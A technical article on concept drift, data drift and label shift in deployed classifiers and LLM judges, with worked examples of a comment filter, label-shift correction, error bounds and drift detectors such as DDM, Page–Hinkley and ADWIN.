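# Concept and data drift in deployed classifiers and evaluators

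## What can change after a classifier or judge is deployed

In machine learning, drift is any change over time in a deployed model's inputs or in the answers that count as correct for them. It matters because developers usually build a model once, using data from one period, and then rely on it for months or years.

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a card payment "fraudulent" or "legitimate", or a comment "abusive" or "acceptable". Its developers fit it to past examples, each with a reference label, which is a label from a person that they treat as correct. Those examples come from the training distribution. The inputs and correct labels encountered in use come from the deployment distribution, which may differ. A test on examples from March therefore measures accuracy in July only to the extent that the inputs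 and their correct labels are similar in both months.

Large language models (LLMs) are now used as judges that read another system's output, such as a shop chatbot's replies, and score it or compare it with an alternative against criteria in ordinary language. An LLM judge typically gets its task from a prompt rather than from thousands of labelled examples, but its developers still have to check it against human ratings. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) used 600 German–English e-commerce conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization, and the judge had to match the average human rating. Like a classifier's training labels, such ratings date from a particular period.

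### What moves and what stays fixed

Write x for an input and y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every pair, and it splits in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In the first product, P(x) describes which inputs arrive and P(y|x) how probable each label is for a given input. In the second, P(y) is the share of each class and P(x|y) describes what the members of a class look like. The types of drift differ in which of these terms hold still:

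- Data drift, or covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not.
- Concept drift: P(y|x) changes, so that the same input now has a different correct label or label probability.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that covers data drift, label shift and concept drift. A classifier picks out relevant property news for a reader who is looking for an apartment. If a new editor changes the writing style, the inputs change but the same articles stay relevant, which is data drift. If a crisis brings more articles about dwelling houses and fewer about holiday homes, the proportions of relevant and irrelevant articles change, which is label shift. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, some articles that were irrelevant become relevant even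 though their text is the same, which is concept drift.

The categories in this list overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x), so a new class share also changes P(y|x) wherever the classes resemble each other (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*). Such a change is formally concept drift as well as label shift. The term "label shift" is still useful because it adds the information that P(x|y) has not changed. If the classes do not resemble each other at all, a new class share leaves P(y|x) unchanged and is both label shift and data drift.

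Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, choose between the two products, P(y)P(x|y) and P(x)P(y|x), according to whether the class causes the inputs or the inputs cause the class. They use the first for medical diagnosis, because the disease produces the symptoms, and the second for card fraud, where they take the user's behaviour to determine the class. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, doubt that this distinction helps much, because in many real tasks some inputs are causes of the class and others are effects, and the learning algorithm uses only the correlation. The definitions above don't depend on any claim about causes.

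Concept drift, a change in the probability P(y|x) of a label y given an input x, cannot be measured for inputs that never occurred before. If a slang word did not exist last year, there was no probability last year that a comment containing it was abusive, so there is no change in that probability to measure. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states this formally. When some inputs in deployment fall outside the range of the training distribution, the average of the old P(y|x) over the deployment inputs is arbitrary.

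### A comment filter

A news site's filter might screen 1,000 comments, of which 100 are abusive. It catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so it flags 170 comments, or 17% of the total. Its recall, the share of abusive comments it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are abusive, is 80/170, or 47%.

Now suppose that people write the same comments as before, but the site's users come to regard a certain kind of jibe as abuse. This makes another 50 of the 1,000 comments abusive, and the filter flags none of them. It still flags 170 comments, 80 of them correctly, so the flag rate stays at 17% and precision at 47%. But there are now 150 abusive comments, so recall falls to 80/150, or 53%.

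No monitor on the filter's inputs or outputs would detect this change. The inputs are the same and the output depends only on the input, so every statistic of either stays the same, including the full distribution of the filter's internal scores. Moderators who review only flagged comments would also find nothing wrong. The change appears among the 830 unflagged comments, where the number that count as abusive has risen from 20 (2.4%) to 70 (8.4%), and finding them requires new labels. Archived labels, made under the old standard, would still give a recall of 80%.

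Data drift and label shift affect a filter for abusive comments differently. Suppose a fifth of abusive comments use slang, of which the filter catches 40%, and the rest use plain insults, of which it catches 90%. Overall, it catches 80% of abuse. If slang grows to three fifths of abuse, which is data drift, the filter catches only 60% overall, although its catch rate for each type is unchanged. If the amount of abuse doubles but the mix stays the same, which is label shift, the filter still catches 80%, but it misses twice as many abusive comments.

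| Situation | Abusive share | Flag rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 17% | 47% | 80% |
| Data drift: more abuse in slang | 10% | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| Label shift: twice as much abuse | 20% | 24% | 67% | 80% |
| Concept drift: a jibe becomes abuse | 15% | 17% | 47% | 53% |

The flag rates follow from an equation that González and colleagues use, with p for the abusive share:

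flag rate = recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same under label shift, so solving for p estimates the new class share without new labels. Under the concept drift in the last row, the same calculation returns the old 10% because it uses rates that are no longer accurate.

IEEE's *Concept drift*, a current overview, treats a change in P(y|x) as the only kind that actually harms a model. The slang row is a counterexample: recall drops to 60% while every comment keeps its label. It is true that the best possible decision about a given comment depends only on P(y|x) and so survives data drift. A fitted filter, however, falls short of the best possible one in places, and as González and colleagues note, performance suffers when kinds of input that were scarce in training become common. Label shift can move even the best decision rule. Moreno-Torres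 and colleagues work through two bell-shaped classes whose shares go from 50–50 to 80–20, and the best threshold moves toward the rarer class. (They offer a covariate-shift example with a similar result, but there the best boundary could not have moved unless P(y|x) had changed as well.)

### Sudden, gradual, recurring and feedback-driven change

These definitions compare two moments but don't describe how the change happens between them. Drift is sudden when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one of a different calibration. It is gradual when the old sensor slowly wears out, or when a reader moves to a new interest but keeps returning to the old one for a while. Gama and colleagues call the first of these gradual cases "incremental" and use "gradual" only for the second. Webb and colleagues found the existing definitions of gradual drift too imprecise to classify actual cases and proposed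 measurements instead. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, and its path length is the total distance covered between them. A drift that ends at the distribution where it started has zero magnitude, however long its path, so a monitor that compares only this January with last January will miss it if it happened between those dates.

Some changes recur, such as fraud patterns that spike every year around Black Friday (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025, *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*). *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) argues that predictable changes, like summers being hotter than winters, are part of the concept and should not count as drift.

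Much of this disagreement depends on what x includes. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat trace concept drift to circumstances that influence the right answer but are missing from the input. One of their examples is weather rules that vary by season. If x omits the date, the same barometer reading calls for different forecasts in January and July, so P(y|x) changes. Adding the date to x lets one rule cover the whole year, and the arrival of winter then changes only P(x). For the comment filter, the hidden circumstance is a norm, a community's shared standard for what is acceptable, which may differ from any written policy. The text of a comment does not contain the norm, and adding a date helps only if the norm changes on a schedule.

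In feedback-driven change, the model's own predictions alter the data it later receives. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which raises that risk. Sometimes people try to defeat the model, as spammers do when they find ways around a filter. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) stresses that feedback can occur without such intent. For example, when enough drivers follow a navigation system to the fastest route, that route becomes congested and the prediction fails.

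The usual response is to retrain on the newest data, but repeated retraining can settle on a model that isn't the best one to deploy, as a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that an event will happen with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the feedback from the prediction. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model fitted before any deployment has θ = 0.2. Retraining on the data that results from each deployment gives 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. But the squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), about 0.33, because a more extreme prediction makes the outcome more predictable. The analysis also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever it is deployed. That would be a strong assumption on a comment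 site, where users respond to the filter and norms also change independently of it.

### How the vocabulary grew

The term "concept drift" goes back at least to *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986). The paper presented STAGGER, a program that learned from examples one at a time and had to distinguish failed predictions caused by noise from those caused by a change in the concept. Schlimmer and Granger compared this task to that of a fox revising its idea of prey when a rabbit's coat turns brown in summer. In this line of work, the "concept" was the rule that sorts examples into classes, so drift meant a change in that rule.

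Researchers who compared one training set with one test set, rather than studying a continuous stream, developed a separate vocabulary under the heading "dataset shift", a term from a 2009 book. By 2012, researchers were using the vocabulary inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found "covariate shift" used both for cases where P(y|x) stays the same and for cases where it changes.

The 2014 survey by Gama and colleagues in ACM Computing Surveys defined "concept drift" as any change in the joint distribution. It distinguished "real" concept drift, a change in P(y|x), from "virtual" drift, a change in P(x), and listed several earlier, incompatible meanings of "virtual". *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) and IEEE also use the broad definition. Cabrera Martin and colleagues use "concept drift" only for changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and "data drift" for changes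 in the inputs. A method said to detect concept drift may therefore detect only changes in P(x), in which case it would not detect the change in the comment filter.

### Four moving parts in a judge's evaluation

Suppose a shop has a judge score its chatbot's replies from 1 to 5, and the weekly average falls from 4.2 to 3.9. The cases may have changed, because customers have begun to ask harder questions. The chatbot, the system under evaluation, may have got worse. Or the judge may have changed. It usually runs on a provider's servers, so the provider can replace the model, and a colleague can edit the scoring prompt. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, points out that a team that guesses wrong may roll back a healthy product, or ship a real fault because it blamed the judge.

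The human standard can also change. Customers who once liked a chatty, personal tone may come to find it intrusive. Such a change cannot explain the fall to 3.9, since the judge's scores do not depend on what customers now think. As with the comment filter, it would show up only in a comparison with new human ratings.

The judge's input x is the customer's question together with the chatbot's reply. New questions and a new chatbot both change P(x), and a new human standard changes P(y|x). A new judge changes how the data are scored but leaves both parts of the joint distribution the same. The older vocabulary has no word for this kind of change, presumably because the owner of an ordinary classifier knows when it has been replaced.

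The term "judge drift" has two nearly opposite meanings. Li uses it for a change in the judge's own scoring, for instance after a new model version. Kleinkop and colleagues use it for a fixed judge that agrees less and less with the human evaluation policy because users, policies or the mix of cases have changed. "Judge change" is a clearer name for the first, and "loss of agreement" for the second.

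This difference determines which checks are useful. Li's method relies on an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with fixed human labels that the current judge rescores at intervals. Changes in the chatbot or its customers can't affect those items, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. Steady anchor scores are no evidence that the judge still agrees with people on live cases, because the items may no longer resemble those cases and their labels record what people thought when the set was made.

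## What theory says can be learned without new labels

People need time to produce reference labels, while new inputs arrive constantly without extra work. The operator of the comment filter might therefore have labels for last year's comments but not for this month's. If P is the old distribution and Q is the new one, the operator can estimate P(x, y) from the old data and Q(x) from the new comments, but has no direct evidence about Q(y|x), the current relation between comments and labels.

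That gap limits any attempt to work out a classifier's current accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without restrictions on the classifier, P(x, y) and Q(x) determine its accuracy only if they also determine Q(y|x). That requires an assumption about how the distribution changed, such as data drift or label shift. Concept drift in general is not enough, because it allows Q(y|x) to be anything.

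### Two worlds with the same comments

Suppose that this month's comments are just like last year's, and consider two worlds that differ only in what users count as abuse. In world A, users apply the old standard. In world B, they now regard the jibe from the earlier example as abuse, so the filter's recall has dropped from 80% to 53%. The old labelled comments and the new unlabelled ones are the same in both worlds, so a monitor that uses only these data must raise an alarm equally often in both. If its false-alarm rate is 5% in world A, it detects the drop in world B only 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random at that rate. Checking after every comment, as the sequential alarms in the next section do, doesn't help, because it only adds more inputs that are the same in both worlds.

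Estimates of performance have the same problem. Any estimate of recall has to be the same in both worlds, so it is off by at least 13 points in one of them. In the most extreme pair of worlds, every label in B is the opposite of the label in A. A classifier's error rates in the two worlds then add to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) used such pairs in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* to show that some popular assumptions cannot guarantee success for any learning algorithm.

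This is a worst-case argument. It rules out a guarantee, but how often concept drift occurs in real datasets is a matter for experiments.

### Reweighting old labels when only the inputs change

Under data drift the old labels are still right, but the old mix of comments is out of date. The remedy is to count each old example in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. Let ℓ be 1 when the classifier gets a pair (x, y) wrong and 0 otherwise. The new error rate is the sum of Q(x) Q(y|x) ℓ over all pairs. Data drift allows P(y|x) to replace Q(y|x), and multiplying and dividing by P(x) then gives:

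new error = Σ Q(x) P(y|x) ℓ = Σ P(x) P(y|x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × ℓ

The right-hand side is an average over the old labelled data, with each example given the importance weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). The weights depend only on the inputs, so they require no new labels.

In the earlier example, slang rose from a fifth of abusive comments to three fifths, so each old slang comment gets a weight of 3 and each old plain insult a weight of ½. In the old sample, the filter caught 8 of the 20 abusive comments in slang and 72 of the 80 plain insults. The weighted recall is (3 × 8 + ½ × 72) / (3 × 20 + ½ × 80) = 60/100, which is the correct new figure.

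Because the formula divides by P(x), every kind of input in the new data must also have occurred in the old data. This overlap condition fails for slang that nobody used last year, since there are no old labels to weight.

Weak overlap is a problem too, because it makes the weighted average less precise. If n old examples have equally noisy losses, their weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of n/E[w²] examples, where E[w²] is the mean squared weight. In the slang example, E[w²] is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × ¼ = 2, so 100 labelled abusive comments give about the precision of 50. But if some type of comment goes from 1% of the old data to 50% of the new, its weight is 50 and E[w²] is about 25. A thousand labels then give about the precision of 40, because only ten of the old comments represent half of the current traffic.

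Developers can also use the weights to refit a model. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when this helps. In large samples, weighting by Q(x)/P(x) is best if the model is too simple for the true relation, like a straight line fitted to a curve, because the best fit then depends on where the inputs lie. If the model can represent the true relation, unweighted fitting is best. For moderate samples, Shimodaira chose weights between these two, using an estimate of the expected loss. An operator who only wants the error rate of an existing filter needs the full weights whether or not the model can represent the true relation.

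Every result in this section depends on P(y|x) staying the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives two examples with the same data, and reweighting succeeds completely in one and fails completely in the other. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The available classifiers are thresholds, which predict 1 below some point and 0 above it. On the old data the best threshold is 0.7, which is wrong only above 0.9.

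Now let all the new inputs fall between 0.9 and 1. Reweighting discards the old data below 0.9, and the remaining labels are all 1, so the best threshold moves to 1. Reweighting therefore cuts the error rate from 100% to 0% if the new labels are also 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they have changed to 0.

### Recovering class shares when only the proportions change

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical hospital model for detecting pneumonia. Its developers trained it in August, when 0.1% of the X-rays showed pneumonia. In January the model marks 5% as positive. More people may be ill, but the disease presumably looks the same on an X-ray, so label shift is a reasonable assumption. The true rate of illness may differ from 5%, however, because the model makes mistakes.

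Their correction uses the flag-rate equation from the previous section. Because a fixed classifier's output depends only on x, label shift leaves its hit rate (its recall) and its false-positive rate unchanged. For the comment filter these are 80% and 10%, so with q for the new abusive share:

flag rate = 0.80q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.10 + 0.70q

q = (flag rate − 0.10) / 0.70

If the flag rate rises from 17% to 31%, the abusive share rises from 10% to (0.31 − 0.10)/0.70 = 30%.

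With more classes, these rates form a confusion matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that the classifier outputs class i for a member of class j. The shares of the classifier's outputs equal C times the true class shares, so multiplying the new output shares by the inverse of C recovers the new class shares. This works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as C is invertible and every class in the new data occurred in the old data.

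The estimated share also gives weights for retraining, which here are 30/10 = 3 for abusive comments and 70/90 = 0.78 for acceptable ones. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that such weights can also update a classifier's probabilities directly. A comment that had a 50% chance of being abusive under the old shares now has a 79% chance (3/(3 + 0.78)), if the original 50% was accurate.

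Dividing by 0.70 makes any error in the flag rate about 1.4 times larger. For a poor filter with a hit rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the error would be 10 times larger. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues proved also grows without limit as the confusion matrix approaches one with no inverse. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns of this amplification when the method runs on a continuous stream. Estimates can also be impossible. With the first filter, a flag rate of 8% would give an abusive share of −3%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining.

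Now suppose the flag rate rose to 31% for a different reason. The site still gets 100 abusive comments per 1,000, and the filter flags 80 of them. But 200 of the 900 harmless comments now quote the crude lyrics of a hit song. The filter flags 160 of those, along with 70 of the other 700, for a total of 310 flagged comments. The formula again gives an abusive share of 30%, although the true share is still 10%. Because the filter flags the song quotations at the same 80% rate as abuse, the formula counts all 200 of them as abusive.

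The answer changes again if the operator assumes data drift. With the flag as the only input feature, this assumption means that 47% of flagged comments and 2.4% of unflagged ones are still abusive. Since 31% of comments are flagged, the abusive share is 0.31 × 0.47 + 0.69 × 0.024, or about 16%.

| Explanation for a flag rate of 31% | Abusive share | Precision | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift, with the flag as the only feature | 16% | 47% | 18% |
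| Label shift | 30% | 77% | 13% |
| Harmless song quotations | 10% | 26% | 25% |

An operator who assumed label shift would conclude that precision had risen from 47% to 77%, when in the song case it had fallen to 26%. Garg and colleagues give a general example using two classes with bell-shaped distributions. For any classifier, the same data imply one error rate under data drift and another under label shift, so no single method can be right in both cases.

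Lipton and colleagues offer a partial check on label shift, which is to reweight the old comments by the estimated class weights and compare the result with the new comments. The song quotations would probably fail it, since no weighting of the old comments produces them. But if the 200 extra comments were familiar kinds of insults that users now take as friendly banter, the inputs would be exactly what a real tripling of abuse would produce, and they would pass the check. The paper's experiments don't test this risk because they simulate label shift by resampling the classes of standard image collections, which guarantees that the assumption holds.

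*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to an LLM judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect. The judge's rate of accepting correct answers replaces the hit rate, and its rate of accepting incorrect answers replaces the false-positive rate. Both rates come from a sample with human labels. The formula divides by the difference between them, which is called Youden's J.

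*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the correction while varying the share of correct answers. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.007, whereas the paper's own method was off by as much as 0.14. But the correction's estimates were again noisy because J was only about 0.44.

The judge's two rates can change when the system under evaluation does. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two models' answers to exam-style biology questions. J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. The comparison multiplies any mismatch in the rates by 1/J. Sharing one set of rates between the two models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign, which made the better model appear worse. A shop that replaces its chatbot but keeps its old judge calibration runs the same risk.

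### An error bound with a term that needs new labels

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound on the new error rate that assumes neither data drift nor label shift. Let H be the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all linear ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies:

new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + ½d + 4√[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

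- The old error comes from the old labelled data. (Strictly, it is the true old error rate, which a large labelled sample approximates.)
- The divergence d measures how far the inputs have moved. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones, and d is twice the largest gap between those fractions. It requires no labels.
- The square-root term allows for sampling error in d. Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each period, and D is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are.
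- The joint error λ is the lowest total of old error and new error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

The proof uses h*, the classifier that achieves λ. The new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on new inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on old inputs by at most ½d, and their disagreement rate on old inputs is at most the sum of their old errors. The old and new errors of h* add up to λ.

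In the example of the jibe that became abuse, the filter's old error was 11%, from 20 missed comments and 90 wrongly flagged ones per 1,000. The inputs did not change, so d is zero, and with enough data the sampling term is negligible. The old and new standards differ on 50 of every 1,000 comments, and any classifier is wrong about each of those under one standard or the other, so λ is at least 5%. If H contains a classifier that follows either standard perfectly, λ is exactly 5%. The bound is then 11% + 5% = 16%, which equals the filter's actual new error, so λ accounts for the whole increase.

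Part of λ is an error rate on the new data, so calculating it requires new labels. Old labels and new inputs are not enough, because they are identical in worlds A and B, while λ is 0% in A and 5% in B. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, confirms that λ is still the obstacle in current versions of the bound. Reweighting the old data to reduce the divergence can raise λ by any amount, and an operator without new labels would not detect the increase. Stavropoulos also derives a sharper bound, in which a different training objective removes the old-error term but not λ. λ also remains in the bound for algorithms that may refuse to produce a classifier when the new inputs look too different.

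Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expected the old and new labelling rules to differ little in practice. This is plausible in their example of adapting a spam filter to a new user, because people mostly agree about what spam is. It is less safe to assume when the labels record a norm.

A small λ is still needed even if we assume data drift, where P(y|x) stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* shows this with a fine grid of points. The old inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the new inputs are the even-numbered ones. Threshold classifiers can hardly separate the two groups, so the divergence is tiny. No input occurs in both periods, so P(y|x) has not changed for any input that the old data cover. Yet the new labels could be all 0 or all 1. Free text poses a similar problem. Few comments recur word for word, so a sample offers little chance to test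 whether identical comments have kept their labels.

The bound is more useful for explaining error than for estimating it. If D is 1,000 and each period has a million inputs, the sampling term is about 0.68 at 95% confidence, so the bound would allow an error rate of 68% even if every other term were zero.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence and disagreement

More practical methods estimate a classifier's accuracy from its own outputs on the new data. Performance estimation without labels commonly assumes that P(y|x) has not changed, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Each method below also makes a more specific assumption.

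The simplest way to estimate a classifier's accuracy without new labels is to average its confidence in its predictions. If its average confidence is 89%, the estimated error rate is 11%. This estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on the new data, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. But a classifier calibrated on old data is often no longer calibrated after drift, even pure data drift, as *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes.

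Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which needs a weaker kind of match. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples below it equals the old error rate. For a filter with an 11% error rate, 11% of old comments fall below the threshold. If 15% of new comments fall below it, the estimated new error rate is 15%. The method also assumes that the share below the threshold still equals the error rate on the new data.

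The assumption held up well in many of Garg and colleagues' tests. Across new versions of the ImageNet photo collection, the method's estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the corresponding errors were 7.1 and 11.0 points. The method did worse when the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups of known classes. On one set of animal photographs, its average error was 4.2 points for subgroups seen in training and 11.4 for new ones. Garg and colleagues also constructed a case in which narrowing the range of a feature that genuinely predicts the class makes the method overestimate accuracy.

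Another method trains two models on the same data with different random settings and uses their rate of disagreement on new inputs as the estimated error rate. It also depends on calibration on the new data, and it misses errors when both models make the same mistake on a new kind of comment. On CivilComments, its estimates were off by 16.7 points.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, use disagreement to obtain an upper bound instead. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The extra disagreement, plus a margin for sampling error, is added to the old error. This requires three assumptions:

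- One labelling rule holds in both periods, which sets λ to zero.
- Where old and new inputs overlap, the original classifier is wrong no more often on the new data than on the old.
- Elsewhere, the critic's extra disagreement with the classifier is at least as large as that of the true labels.

In their experiments the bounds were tighter than those of an earlier version without the overlap assumption, and remained reliable.

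Other recent methods make assumptions about how common each class is. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a detector's outputs with the class shares in its training data. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, and unlike estimates based on average confidence, they did not get steadily worse as the outputs shifted. But because the reference is the old class shares, a real change in those shares could look like detector error. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with how widely the predictions spread across classes. That spread is presumably informative only if the true classes stay reasonably balanced.

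None of these estimates would change when the jibe starts to count as abuse, because the comments stay the same. With enough data, the bound from *ODD* would settle at the old error of 11%, below the true error of 16%.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds a similar limit for classifiers that output a set of possible labels, and recommends labelling a sample of the new data when nothing restricts the shift. For the comment filter, that sample could be small. Among 200 randomly chosen unflagged comments, moderators would find about 17 abusive ones under the new standard, compared with about 5 under the old one.

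## How drift detectors work and what they guarantee

After moderators label some new comments, the operator has to decide whether a rise in errors is more than chance, usually every day or week. A drift detector automates this decision by computing a statistic from incoming data and raising an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. We can compare detectors using the example of a filter whose error rate jumps from 10% to 25%.

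### Monitoring the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. It needs a label for each prediction it uses. If the error rate over the first i labelled comments is pᵢ, its standard deviation is sᵢ = √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i]. DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, and has two limits:

- Warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2s_min
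- Drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3s_min

When the error rate reaches the drift limit, DDM trains a new model on the examples that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls before reaching that limit, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

Suppose the filter has made 90 errors on 900 labelled comments, and pᵢ + sᵢ is now at its lowest. Then p_min is 10% and s_min is 1%, so the drift limit is 13%. If the error rate jumps to 25%, DDM raises an alarm after about 140 more labels. If the jump came after 9,000 comments at the same 10% error rate, the alarm would take about 400 labels, because pᵢ averages over all the comments before the jump as well.

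On Australian electricity prices, DDM cut a decision tree's error rate for the final day from 18.7% to 10.4% by selecting recent training data. It raised no alarm on census data collected at a single time. But its two- and three-standard-deviation thresholds come from a normal approximation for a single test. DDM tests after every label and compares each result with the best so far. It has no proven limit on false alarms over a whole stream.

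The Page–Hinkley test, which builds on a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, adds up how far recent values exceed their running mean. Let xₜ be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and let x̄ₜ be the mean so far. A common version is:

Sₜ = max(0, a·Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − x̄ₜ − c)

The slack c absorbs minor fluctuations, and a is a forgetting factor just below 1. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. In CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, the defaults are 0.005 for c, 0.9999 for a and 50 for the threshold. If the running mean stayed at 10%, each comment after the jump would add 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.005 = 0.145 to S on average, and S would take about 345 labels to reach 50. The real delay is longer because the mean also rises. Lowering the threshold to 5 would cut the fixed-mean estimate to about 35 labels but cause more false alarms.

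An operator who doesn't know the distribution of the values has to choose the Page–Hinkley threshold by running the test on drift-free data. Li notes that a threshold set this way controls false alarms only for streams of the length used to set it.

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, removed the need to guess how fast change will happen. Their algorithm, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent values. After each new value, it considers the ways to cut the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. It drops the older part if the two means differ by at least:

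√[½(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)]

Here n is n₀ + n₁, and the user chooses δ. If the mean has not changed, the probability of a false cut at any one step is at most δ. With 900 comments from before the jump and δ at 5%, ADWIN would cut the window after about 360 new labels. A tighter version of the formula, which uses the variance of the values, would need about 250. Each cut removes outdated data, so a long stretch of data from before the change doesn't dilute later estimates.

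ADWIN's guarantee covers only a single step. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that the number of implicit tests grows as the stream gets longer, and the overall false-alarm rate grows with it.

### Comparing old and new samples

Labels can arrive late or never. Alencar, Weigert Cassales and colleagues (2026) study this problem experimentally in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*. According to *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023), missing or late labels rule out many early detectors and force operators to rely on statistics of the inputs. A two-sample test compares old inputs with new ones, or a model's old outputs with its new ones.

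The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on a single number per item, such as the filter's abuse score. For every possible score, it compares the share of old comments at or below that score with the share of new ones. The statistic is the largest gap between these shares. With n comments in each sample, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). With 1,000 comments in each sample, this threshold is about 6.1 percentage points.

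Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole texts or images. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are:

MMD² = (average similarity of two old items) + (average similarity of two new items) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new item)

If the kernel is 1 for two comments of the same type and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared changes in each type's share. When slang grows from 20% to 60% of abusive comments and plain insults shrink from 80% to 40%, MMD² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. With a kernel that treats slang and plain insults as identical, the test would not detect this change. To find a threshold, the operator repeatedly pools the old and new comments, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates MMD². The result is significant at the 5% level if the original MMD² is in the top 5% of the recalculated values.

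A classifier test trains a new classifier to tell old comments from new ones and measures its accuracy on comments held out from training. If nothing has changed, the classifier can beat 50% only by luck. On 1,000 held-out comments, half from each period, anything above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. The operator can also look at the comments it classifies most confidently to see what is new.

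Each of these tests controls the false-alarm rate for a single comparison of independent items, with sample sizes set in advance. Like any monitor without new labels, they would miss the jibe that became abuse. They also raise alarms over harmless changes, a limitation of this kind of monitoring noted in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review. Larger samples make these alarms more likely. With 100,000 scores per sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold falls to 0.6 points, so a trivial change in writing style could set off an alarm.

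### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

If an operator runs a test at the 5% significance level every week on a fresh sample, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, even if nothing changes. Retesting all the accumulated data after every label raises the probability of a false alarm more slowly, because each test shares most of its data with the one before. But that probability still approaches 100% if monitoring continues indefinitely.

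Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of up to 1,000 values with a constant mean. A standard method with a nominal 10% false-alarm rate kept to that rate when they used it once, at a sample size chosen in advance, but soon exceeded it when they checked continuously. In Li's experiments with an LLM judge, a test at the 5% level on a rolling window raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

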